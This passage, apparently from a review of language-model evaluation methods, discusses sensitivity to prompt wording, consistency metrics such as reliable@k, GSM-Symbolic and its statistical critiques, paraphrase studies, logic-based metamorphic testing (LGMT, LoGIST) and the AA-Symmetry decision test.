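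Some reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scorer instead of the model. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested Gemma 2 on multiple-choice science questions with 12 prompt templates. Its accuracy across the templates had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points when they scored answers by the probabilities the model gave to the options, but half a point when a judge model graded its responses. This explanation doesn't apply to count rules, because a nine-word answer breaks an eight-word limit. It may apply to some failures in the study by Dong and colleagues, where the strict check could fail a response for an introductory line or a few formatting marks.

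### Average, worst case and number of wordings

Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting three figures alongside the usual score:

mean = average pass rate over all wordings
worst form = pass rate with the least successful wording
wording gap = highest pass rate − lowest pass rate

Across the first six wordings tested, the mean score was 42.5%, the worst wording scored 28.9% and the gap was 21.2 points. Testing only the plain wording, which scored 49.5%, would have overstated performance.

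The worst form is the score on the single wording that does worst over all tasks, whereas a task fails reliable@*k* if the model fails any of its *k* wordings. If Model D fails one of the five wordings of each instruction, and its failures are spread evenly across the wordings, its worst form is 80%, the same as its mean, but its reliable@5 is 0%.

An average becomes more precise with more wordings. If pass rates have a standard deviation *s* across wordings, the standard error of an average over *k* randomly chosen wordings is

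standard error = *s* / √*k*

Scores on the six wordings have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so their average has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take 16 wordings. The researchers chose deliberately varied wordings, so a test with everyday ones may need fewer. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same spread of scores and stability of rankings as more than 100, though on only one set of questions.

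Each added wording can only lower a worst-case score or leave it unchanged. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Llama 2 70B's average worst score was 29.2 with one wording, 14.0 with five, 9.9 with ten and 9.4 with eleven. The decline had slowed but not stopped at eleven, so worst-case scores are comparable only if they use the same number of wordings, and preferably the same wordings.

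A low percentile, such as the score that 95% of wordings exceed, avoids this problem because it doesn't keep falling as the list of wordings grows. Estimating it requires many wordings, but *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) describes a method that reduces the computation needed. The method tests each template on only a sample of the questions and uses a statistical model to predict the remaining results.

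Which figure to use depends on who writes the prompts. A developer who sends one fixed prompt thousands of times mainly needs the pass rate for that prompt, and can try several wordings and keep the best. For a chatbot whose users phrase their requests differently, the average across wordings better predicts how often it will fail. Reliable@*k* is useful when everyone who asks for the same thing must get a response that follows the rules, but only if the versions of the prompt all ask for the same thing.

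## GSM-Symbolic and later tests: mathematics problems reworded and renumbered

Because a school arithmetic problem has one right answer, researchers can change its wording or numbers and check whether a model still solves it. The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers released in October 2024. The models it covered are now old, but people still cite it as evidence that language models can't reason.

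Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables and gave each number a range, with conditions that keep the answer a whole number. This is a simplified version of one template:

*[Name] has x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to t toys. How many balls are in the tube?*

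The answer is always *t* − *x* − *y* − *z*. The first row below has the original GSM8K values, and the second has invented ones from within the template's ranges:

| | *x* | *y* | *z* | *t* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| New instance | 48 | 27 | 35 | 230 | 120 |

The researchers generated 50 instances of each template, which gave them 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models on all of them.

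The same method solves both toy problems, but their answers differ, so a model that answers 14 to the first and 121 to the second has made a mistake without contradicting itself. Renumbering therefore tests robustness, meaning whether a model stays accurate after a change that doesn't affect the method. It doesn't test consistency, which requires problems with the same answer. Two other changes in the study, changing only the names and adding an irrelevant clause, do keep the answer the same. But Mirzadeh and colleagues scored these by accuracy too, and did not report how often a model's two answers agreed.

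### The 2024 results

Scores varied from one set of 100 problems to the next. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers caused more variation than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was at the high end of the range for the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some GSM8K problems may have leaked into the models' training data.

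Adding irrelevant clauses to the problems caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 63.0%. Showing a model eight solved instances of the same problem, without the extra clause, often made little difference.

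Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduce steps from their training data, a process they called pattern matching.

### How much of the change was chance?

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) applied basic statistics to the published results. If a model solves each problem with probability *p*, luck alone makes its score vary between sets of 100:

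standard deviation = √(100 *p*(1 − *p*))

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%, so its standard deviation would be 3.8 problems. Over 50 sets, the best and worst scores would typically be about 17 points apart, slightly more than the actual gap. The formula also explains why scores varied more when the researchers added steps to the problems, another of the 2024 findings. The standard deviation is largest at *p* = 50%, and harder problems moved most models closer to 50%.

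For most models, the drop from the original problems to the new ones was also within the range of chance. In the ICLR Blogposts analysis, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference, three did worse on the new problems and Llama 3 8B did better. With only 100 original problems, a score of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a real drop of five points could easily go unnoticed. Pooling models gave weak evidence of an overall decline, with a p-value of 0.047 for the largest model from each of seven families and 0.078 for the smallest.

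Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their statistical method treats instances of one template as related, since a model that fails one is likely to fail others. Accuracy changed significantly for 8 of the 20 models.

### Larger numbers make harder sums

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the new numbers close to the originals, but the toy template can't generate the problem it came from. Its ranges require at least 100 toys and 85 bouncy balls, while the original has 62 toys and 14 bouncy balls.

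The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated the effect of larger numbers on accuracy by measuring how well two small models add numbers of different lengths. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges, and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's full 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than one point. These estimates come from a single template, but Długosz and colleagues compared the full sets and confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers.

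They then measured how much arithmetic each problem involves:

number load = Σ log₁₀ *n*

The sum includes every whole number written in digits. The load is 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.0 for the new instance. Once the researchers accounted for this load, the change in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When models wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, the size of the numbers had no significant effect.

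The remaining failures had several likely causes. Gemma 2B did better when the worked examples in its prompt listed the given quantities first, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to which object. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. They tested only old models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

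### Were the extra clauses irrelevant?

Adding irrelevant clauses to the problems lowered every model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. These drops were the best evidence for the pattern-matching hypothesis until *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* described a new version of the experiment, run in March 2026.

Apple never released its problems with extra clauses, so the new experiment used 945 clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. With all of them included, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then screened the clauses and kept only the 117 it classified as truly irrelevant. It kept one about four of the boys in a problem being siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one about the same bags holding 8 kg each last season, which a reader might take as the weight to use.

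On the 117 remaining problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o is the most informative case because the version tested dates from August 2024, so its recovery must come from the choice of clauses rather than from better training.

This method is partly circular, because a model chose the clauses and may have kept the ones that models find easy to ignore. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36%. The two often disagreed, but the losses were negligible with either selection. The kiwi problem also shows that a clause can mislead without being truly ambiguous. A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so 185 is wrong, but it is natural to assume that size matters to the question. The 2024 drops therefore combine reasoning mistakes with guesses about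 what the question meant, and nobody can separate the two without Apple's problems.

Current models score near the maximum on GSM-Symbolic's ordinary renumbered problems, at least in English. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, describes a later test called MGSM-Pro that covers nine languages. In languages with little training text, many models' scores still dropped sharply when the numbers in the problems changed.

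### Same question, different answers

If researchers reword a question but keep its numbers, the correct answer stays the same, so they can measure consistency directly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models this way on four datasets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K, and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

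They made the paraphrases in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question, following a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or a tone such as formal or casual.
2. A program discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checked that both versions asked for the same thing, and a second model checked that each implied the other.

The models under test ran at temperature zero, which removes most sampling noise but not all of it.

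Let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers wording *j* of question *i* correctly and 0 if not, let *k*ᵢ be the number of wordings, and let *N* be the number of questions. The main measures are

average accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*k*ᵢ) Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ
right on any = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ
right on all = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ
reliability gap = right on any − right on all

A question that the model gets right in four of five wordings adds 0.8 to the first sum, 1 to the second and 0 to the third. "Right on all" is the counterpart of reliable@*k* for questions with one answer. These are some of the results on TruthfulQA:

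| Model | Original wording | Average | Right on any | Right on all | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% | 17.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 35.7% | 38.6% | 63.0% | 16.9% | 46.1 |

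Average accuracy hardly moved, because gains and losses nearly canceled out. Faghih and colleagues took GPT-4.1's most common result across all wordings of each question. It was wrong on 5.8% of the questions the model had originally answered correctly and right on 13.5% of those it had missed. As a share of all questions, the loss was 4.4 percentage points and the gain was 3.2. The researchers argue that leaked test questions can't fully explain such results, since memorizing the original wording wouldn't help a model do better on a new one.

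The study also reports a mismatch rate, which is how often the result on the original wording differs from the most common result. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B had the same accuracy by either method, 16.9%, but a mismatch rate of 23.1%. Some mismatches involve declining to answer, which the study counts as a third category alongside right and wrong. On SimpleQA, the same model's results varied on 47.2% of questions, but it was right on at least one wording for only 2.4%, so nearly all of the variation was between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

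### Faulty paraphrases and lucky guesses

Five people checked about 1,250 paraphrase pairs. They agreed that the meaning was the same for 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA but only 92.4% from GSM8K, where losing one small condition changes the answer. GSM8K questions had an average of 8.4 paraphrases. If 7.6% of these paraphrases were faulty, at random, only about half of the questions (0.924^8.4 ≈ 51%) would have no faulty paraphrases. A perfect model could then fail the "right on all" test for many questions.

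Results from a stricter filter support this concern, at least for strong models. Adding GPT-5 as a second judge raised human agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 12.7%. So faulty paraphrases may have caused around half of the stronger model's mismatches, but they don't explain the weaker model's.

The paper also gives two different "right on all" scores for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another. The lower figure fits the other results better. On average, 5.3% of GPT-4.1's results for a question differed from its most common one. This minority can't exceed half of a question's results, so at least 10.6% of questions must have had mixed results, but a score of 87.2% would allow at most 9.3%. The TruthfulQA results have no such discrepancy, and their gaps are too large for a 2% rate of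 faulty paraphrases alone to explain.

Faghih and colleagues interpret "right on any" as latent knowledge that the model has but can't always retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly, such as the capital of France. That is convincing when a question has thousands of possible answers, but not when only a few are plausible. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each of nine wordings would succeed at least once 61% of the time if its guesses were independent. The gap also tends to grow with the number of paraphrases, just as reliable@*k* falls with *k*.

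To try to recover this knowledge, they asked seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

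### What inconsistency shows about reasoning

The pattern-matching argument is roughly that someone who understands a method will apply it whatever the names, numbers or phrasing. Models' answers change with these details, so, on this argument, they don't understand the method and must be matching the problem to similar ones they have seen.

Understanding a method doesn't guarantee carrying it out correctly. The ICLR Blogposts analysis divides a word problem into two tasks, translating the text into operations and performing them. If a model always translates correctly but gets each operation right 95% of the time, it will solve 86% of problems with three operations and 74% of those with six. Its accuracy will fall as problems require more operations, and it will solve some instances of a template and fail others, even though it chooses the right method every time.

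If a model's answers are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong. But to show that the model's method is at fault, a researcher has to rule out arithmetic slips, misreadings and faulty paraphrases, for example by letting the model use a calculator or by reading its steps.

Even if models really do depend on surface details, people might too. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. One scenario is "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___", with the options "warmer" and "colder". The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove.

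People chose the right completion 71% of the time on average, and small changes to a scenario had large effects. Both people and models were accurate when the soup was on the stove but not when it was on the table. In a related set of scenarios, 79% of people's answers were right when coffee was on the table, but under 1% were right for stew. The errors were not random, since in a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again when it reappeared, and some defended their answers.

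The models made errors similar to people's. Gemma 4 12B's results had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across categories and question formats. To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan identified the attention heads that respond most to a scenario's content, such as whether Ali is near a painting or a mountain, and those that respond most to its abstract structure, such as "north of" or "south of". Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less human-like, while doing the same to the structure-sensitive heads had less effect.

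Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, but they do not conclude that either lacks abstract knowledge. The evidence about mechanisms comes only from the models, because researchers cannot switch off parts of a person's brain in the same way. Some of the errors may also depend on how the question is interpreted. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so a score under 1% means that people read the stew question in a way that made "warmer" seem right. They may have assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, much as a reader of the kiwi problem may assume that the small kiwis matter.

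The comparison undermines the claim that errors caused by irrelevant details prove a system can't reason, because the same standard would disqualify people. These errors are still unacceptable in a model that people rely on. A tenant who gets opposite answers about a lease has the same problem whether they come from a model or a human adviser. The errors are also avoidable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above the human average, and their answers resembled people's less because they avoided many of the same mistakes.

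## LGMT: logic problems rewritten without changing the answer

No program can confirm that two English sentences mean the same thing, which is why some of the paraphrased mathematics problems were faulty. Logic offers a stricter way to produce equivalent problems, because a program can rewrite a formal statement using rules that provably preserve its meaning. Only the result then has to be translated back into English.

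Tests of this kind use metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering that T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu described in 1998. It suits programs whose correct output is unknown or hard to check. The tester checks a relation that must hold between outputs instead of comparing each output with a known answer. For example, sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*, so a program that returns clearly different values for the two has a bug, even if nobody knows the right value.

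### One problem in four versions

In this invented example, the model reads some premises and a conclusion. It should reply "true" if the conclusion follows from the premises, "false" if its opposite follows, and "unknown" if neither does.

| Version | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Every fragile parcel goes by van. Ana's parcel is fragile. | Ana's parcel goes by van. |
| Contrapositive | A parcel that does not go by van is not fragile. Ana's parcel is fragile. | Ana's parcel goes by van. |
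| Renamed predicate | Every parcel with property P goes by van. Ana's parcel has property P. | Ana's parcel goes by van. |
| Reordered premises | Ana's parcel is fragile. Every fragile parcel goes by van. | Ana's parcel goes by van. |

The answer is "true" in all four versions. The rule "if A, then B" and its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A", rule out the same case, here a fragile parcel that doesn't go by van. Renaming a predicate (a property such as "fragile") doesn't change which conclusions follow, provided the new name replaces the old one everywhere.

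If a model answers "true" to the original problem and "true", "unknown" and "true" to three rewrites, its answers differ in one of three pairs, a violation rate of 33%.

The rewriting has to be exact. "Every parcel that goes by van is fragile" resembles the original rule but is its converse, and it changes the right answer to "unknown". A tester who confused the two would record a model's correct change of answer as a fault.

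### How LGMT makes and scores its pairs

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, applied the method to six language models. The name stands for logic-grounded metamorphic testing. Their problems come from three datasets that give each problem both in English and in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some things. The test has four steps:

1. A program rewrites part of the formal version in one of 20 ways.
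2. A language model translates the rewritten statements into English, with instructions not to simplify them or draw conclusions.
3. The model under test answers the original and the rewritten problem in separate requests.
4. A program compares the two answers and counts any difference as a violation.

For *LGMT*, Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) generated 76,298 pairs and sampled 3,091 of them: 2,673 from FOLIO, 325 from ProverQA and 93 from LogicNLI. The results are therefore mostly about FOLIO, a set of problems written by human experts. The researchers released the test as open-source software in October.

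The main measures are all shares of the 3,091 pairs:

- **Violation rate:** the two answers differ.
- **Static accuracy:** the answer to the original is right.
- **Consistent accuracy:** both answers are right.
- **Hidden defect rate:** the answer to the original is right and the other is wrong. This equals static accuracy minus consistent accuracy.
- **False unreported rate:** both answers are wrong and they agree, so the comparison misses the error.

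Only the violation rate can be computed without an answer key. For every pair, the model either answers both problems correctly, gives two different answers (a violation), or gives the same wrong answer twice, so consistent accuracy, the violation rate and the false unreported rate add up to 100%.

### Results for six models

These are the results when the models reasoned step by step without seeing any solved examples:

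| Model | Violation rate | Static accuracy | Consistent accuracy | False unreported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.84% | 73.53% | 60.97% | 18.19% |
| o4-mini | 22.06% | 69.36% | 56.20% | 21.74% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 24.72% | 69.91% | 55.65% | 19.64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.43% | 65.38% | 52.38% | 22.19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.76% | 73.34% | 56.84% | 16.40% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 29.44% | 72.44% | 56.71% | 13.85% |

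All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Accuracy was 65% to 74% on the original problems, but 52% to 61% when models had to answer both versions correctly. Requiring two right answers almost always lowers accuracy, as with reliable@*k*, but the rewritten problems were also harder for the models or were more often faulty. GPT-5.2 went from right to wrong in 16.5% of pairs and from wrong to right in at most 10.3%, the share of all other violations, so its accuracy was at least 6 points lower on the rewritten problems.

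A low violation rate can hide stable mistakes. o4-mini contradicted itself less often than GPT-5.2, but it was right on both versions slightly less often too, because it repeated more of its errors. The effect is clearest in DeepSeek Reasoner's results with the four prompting strategies:

| Prompt | Violation rate | Consistent accuracy | False unreported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 20.67% | 49.89% | 29.44% |
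| Instruction to reason step by step | 29.44% | 56.71% | 13.85% |
| Solved examples | 26.08% | 61.92% | 12.00% |
| Solved examples with reasoning steps | 20.45% | 69.78% | 9.77% |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same violation rate, but the share of pairs the model solved was 20 points higher with the bottom prompt. A tester who saw only the violation rate would conclude that the examples hadn't helped.

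Solved examples with reasoning steps gave every model except DeepSeek Chat its highest consistent accuracy. DeepSeek Chat did slightly better without the steps. The examples with steps did not always reduce contradictions, as Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek Chat had higher violation rates with this prompt than with the problem alone.

### Which rewritings changed the answer

| What changes | Example | Average violation rate |
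|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | Adding "or five times five equals one" | 33.78% |
| Names | "Fragile" becomes "has property P" | 33.06% |
| The form of a statement | "If A, then B" becomes "not A, or B" | 24.81% |
| The set of premises | Reordering or repeating premises | 16.33% |

Adding a false alternative to the conclusion changed 37.50% of answers, the highest rate of any single rewriting, and 53% for DeepSeek Reasoner. Reordering the premises changed 14.83%. The 20 rewritings don't include the contrapositive. The closest is changing "if A, then B" to "not A, or B", which changed 26.50% of answers.

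Zhou and colleagues conclude that models rely on familiar words and phrasing more than on logical structure, a version of the pattern-matching argument. That conclusion depends on the quality of the rewritten problems.

### Are the rewritten problems equivalent?

A problem is rewritten by translating the original English into a formula, rewriting that formula, and translating the result back into English. Logic guarantees equivalence only for the middle step. The October software also checks that step with Z3, a program that can prove two formulas equivalent.

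To audit the last step, Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 of the 4,613 violations. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 in which the English might not match the rewritten formula, and people checked those 54 and confirmed four mistranslations. The software had also misread one answer, bringing the total to five false reports in 360, or about 1.4%. Nobody checked the other 306 by hand, so any mistranslations that GPT-5.4 missed would raise the figure.

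The audit did not cover the step from the original English to the first formula, and the study's showcase example seems to fail there. In the original, one premise is that a text-summarization model is trained with machine-learning algorithms. Other premises rule out unsupervised and reinforcement learning, so the summarization model must be trained with supervised learning. The tested model correctly answered "true".

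The formula for that premise means only that if the summarization model is trained with something, that thing is a machine-learning algorithm. It drops the claim that the summarization model is trained with something. After the program replaced the predicates with names such as "Pre5", the tested model answered "unknown", on the grounds that the premises did not guarantee that such a thing exists. "Unknown" is the right answer to the rewritten problem, although Zhou and colleagues present it as evidence that the tested model relies on meaningful names. The audit would pass this case because the new English matches the formula.

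One bad example doesn't show how common the error is. A theorem prover could catch many such cases by working out the answer from each original formula and comparing it with the dataset's label. Problems where the two differ could then be discarded. For FOLIO, the researchers report removing only formulas that a program couldn't parse. Wrong labels matter less for the violation rate, which doesn't use them, but they distort all the accuracy figures.

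Adding a false alternative causes a different problem. In formal logic, "*q* or a contradiction" always has the same truth value as *q*. In English, the contradiction becomes a statement like "five times five equals one", which can't be refuted from premises about social media or parcels. When the original answer is "false", a reader who uses only the premises could therefore defend "unknown".

The rewritten text is also far less natural. When the software rewrites the conclusion "A large complex is southeast of Baku", the new version includes the words "x bears relation SoutheastOf to baku". Renaming and changes to the conclusion replace the most English with text like this, while reordering leaves every sentence unchanged. The violation rates rise with the amount of English replaced, so they may partly measure how well models read awkward translations of formulas. Trouble reading such text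 would still be a weakness, but a less serious one than failing to see that two ordinary sentences are equivalent.

### Separating rewording from sampling noise

Even with a perfect translation, some answers would change by chance. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner don't allow that setting. Even a temperature of zero doesn't remove all randomness, and they did not report how often a model changed its answer to an identical prompt.

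The effect can be large. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that a model gives answer *k* to the original problem, and *q*ₖ the probability that it gives that answer to the rewritten one. Then

noise on the original = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²
disagreement between versions = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ

If a model answers "true" 90% of the time and "unknown" 10% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time. If the model answers the rewritten problem with the same probabilities, the test will show 18% inconsistency even though the rewording had no effect.

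The control is to send the original problems again, unchanged, and compare how many answers change with how many changed after rewriting. LGMT's records may already contain these repeats. The software sends two requests for each pair, and the 2,673 FOLIO pairs come from at most 995 problems, so it must have sent many of the originals more than once.

It is better to repeat the rewritten problems as well. Suppose the model answers "true" to the rewritten version only 60% of the time and "unknown" otherwise. The two versions now disagree 42% of the time, 24 points above the noise on the original. But two runs of the rewritten version disagree 48% of the time, so the model has mostly become less sure and has not settled on a different answer. Subtracting the average noise of both versions separates the two effects:

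disagreement − average noise = ½ Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

This is zero only when the model gives each answer the same probability in both versions. Here it is 9%. A model that always answered "true" to the original and "unknown" to the rewritten version would score 100%.

### A second study with a noise control

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, measured the noise on the original problems. They generated logic problems with a program, kept the facts and the question fixed, and rewrote only the rules:

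| Rewriting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Material implication | If A, then B | Not A, or B |
| Double negation | A | It is not the case that not A |
| De Morgan's laws | Not (A or B) | Not A and not B |

A mixed set of problems used a randomly chosen rewriting at each step of the reasoning. On this set, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B, also models from 2025, changed between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by up to 20 points.

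For every model, the disagreement was about 20 points above the noise, which is the rate at which answers changed when the prompt stayed the same. If that holds for the model with 37.5% disagreement, its noise must have been about 17%, and a study that didn't measure noise would have attributed all 37.5% to the rewriting. Qwen's noise was much lower, at 2.6%. Chance therefore can't explain most of the disagreement, at least if the models are about as steady on the rewritten problems as on the originals.

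Liu and colleagues also argue that the rewritten problems are not simply harder. They compared the mixed set with the one that used only material implication, and found that o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%. This near-symmetry shows that the two rewritten sets are about equally hard, but not that either is as easy as the original. A 20-point fall in accuracy from the original means that the share of problems that went from right to wrong was 20 points larger than the share that went from wrong to right. A model that was unsure about both rewritten sets would also produce symmetrical changes between them, and only repeated runs of those sets could rule this out.

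These rewritings can also be hard to read. One printed rule begins "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks" and adds two more possibilities, each joined by "or". A reader has to work out from a comma that the negation covers only the first two of the three possibilities. Neither study reports how well people solve the rewritten problems, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty is specific to models.

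Adding the laws of equivalence and short explanations to the prompt did not solve the problem. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed set rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

### Training on logical structure

Liu and colleagues then tried a training method called LoGIST, which gives the model a summary of each problem's logical structure:

1. A program turns the formal version of the problem into a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "true" or "false".
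2. A small neural network converts the diagram into a list of numbers. Its training makes the numbers similar for diagrams with the same structure.
3. The language model receives these numbers at several of its layers while it reasons.

The diagram is useful because equivalent rules produce the same flowchart, as long as the questions come in a fixed order. For "every fragile parcel goes by van", the first question is whether the parcel is fragile. If not, the rule holds. If so, the next question is whether the parcel goes by van, and the rule holds only if it does. The contrapositive produces the same flowchart.

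The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 problems with ordinary if-then rules, so the rewritten forms were new to it. They used supervised training on worked solutions, and two kinds of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, that rewarded correct final answers.

| Training | Disagreement on the mixed set | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 19.0% | 68.3% | 63.5% |
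| Supervised with LoGIST | 15.8% | 69.3% | 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 71.0% | 61.8% |
| PPO with LoGIST | 13.9% | 70.8% | 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% | 70.2% | 62.7% |
| GRPO with LoGIST | 16.6% | 73.0% | 66.8% |

LoGIST more than halved the disagreement after reinforcement learning, but accuracy on the mixed set rose by only 2 to 4 points, so part of the new consistency must be repeated mistakes. With ordinary GRPO, the model was right on both versions of at least 47.9% of problems, since (70.2 + 62.7 − 37.1)/2 = 47.9. It gave different answers on 37.1%, so it made the same mistake twice on at most 15.0%. With LoGIST, it was right on both versions of at most 66.8% and made the same mistake twice on at least 16.6%. If all these figures come from the same runs, repeated mistakes became more common, even though the model also solved more problems.

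The small accuracy gains carried over to other datasets. Adding LoGIST to GRPO raised accuracy from 62.1% to 65.0% on FOLIO and from 62.6% to 65.2% on ProverQA. Writing the diagram out as text in the prompt worked less well, and after supervised training it raised disagreement on the mixed set from 19.0% to 21.3%.

LoGIST needs a formal version of each problem, which a theorem prover could use to solve the problem exactly. The method is more practical if the formal version can be imperfect. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the formulas, 73.6% of them had the right structure, and accuracy on the mixed set fell only from 66.8% to 65.6%.

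### AA-Symmetry: moved options and negated questions

Equivalent problems can also be made without formal logic. For example, reordering the options in a multiple-choice question doesn't change the correct answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced AA-Symmetry, which has 120 questions and 440 variations that reorder the options, swap their labels or negate a yes-or-no question. It is part of an index for decision models, which choose from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each instead of writing text. Such a model might decide which team should handle a customer's complaint.

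AA-Symmetry checks the probabilities as well as the choice. According to the scoring rules that Artificial Analysis publishes, a question scores 0 if the most probable option changes between versions. Otherwise,

score = 1 − range of (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

where *p* is the probability of the chosen option in each version and *K* is the number of options. The fraction is 0 at chance and 1 at certainty. Suppose a model gives the same answer to three versions of a yes-or-no question, with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 80%. The fractions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so the range is 0.3 and the question scores 0.7. Confidence matters here because software often acts on a decision only if its probability passes a threshold.

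The newest scores are in Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026), published on December 7. Snap 1.3, a decision model from Subquadratic, leads the current version of the test with an average of 92 out of 100, up from 81 for its predecessor and ahead of Bison 31B in second place with 89. A changed choice scores 0, so Snap 1.3 changed its choice on at most 8% of questions.

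A model can score high without knowing the answers. On the November version, Mammoth 27B scored 96 and gave the same answer across variations on 99% of questions, compared with 67% for Clef. Artificial Analysis attributes the lead of Mammoth and a related model to how often they confidently reply "I don't know". Snap 1.3 may benefit in the same way, since it attempted only 22% of questions on another test in the index, down from 50% for the previous version.

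Negated questions are also hard to interpret. If a model answers "yes" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", it may have misread "oppose", or it may favor the word "yes" or whichever option comes first. Huang (2026) points out that one can't separate these causes with a single flipped question, because the verdict, the word and its position all change together. Huang therefore varies the question's polarity, the order of the options and their labels independently, which gives eight versions. If the model picks the first option in all eight, for example, its answer depends on position, so its view can't be inferred from it. AA-Symmetry varies similar features but combines them in one score, so a low score doesn't show which of them changed the answer.

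## Tests of several dimensions at once: whether the parts go together

If models that follow format rules were also concise and consistent, one score could summarize all three. Researchers can check this by testing the same models on each dimension and calculating the correlations between their scores. The mismatch between IFBench scores and general ability suggests that some of these correlations are low. However, results from separate studies are hard to combine because the models, settings and prompts differ. A few studies measure several dimensions together.

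### Compliance, planning and paraphrase in three models

Bibra, Kumar and colleagues presented one such test in *Joint Evaluation of Compliance, Planning, and Consistency under Paraphrase* at ICML in 2026. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek 971 factual prompts and measured how well the models followed format constraints, solved multi-step problems, and kept the same wording when a question was paraphrased.

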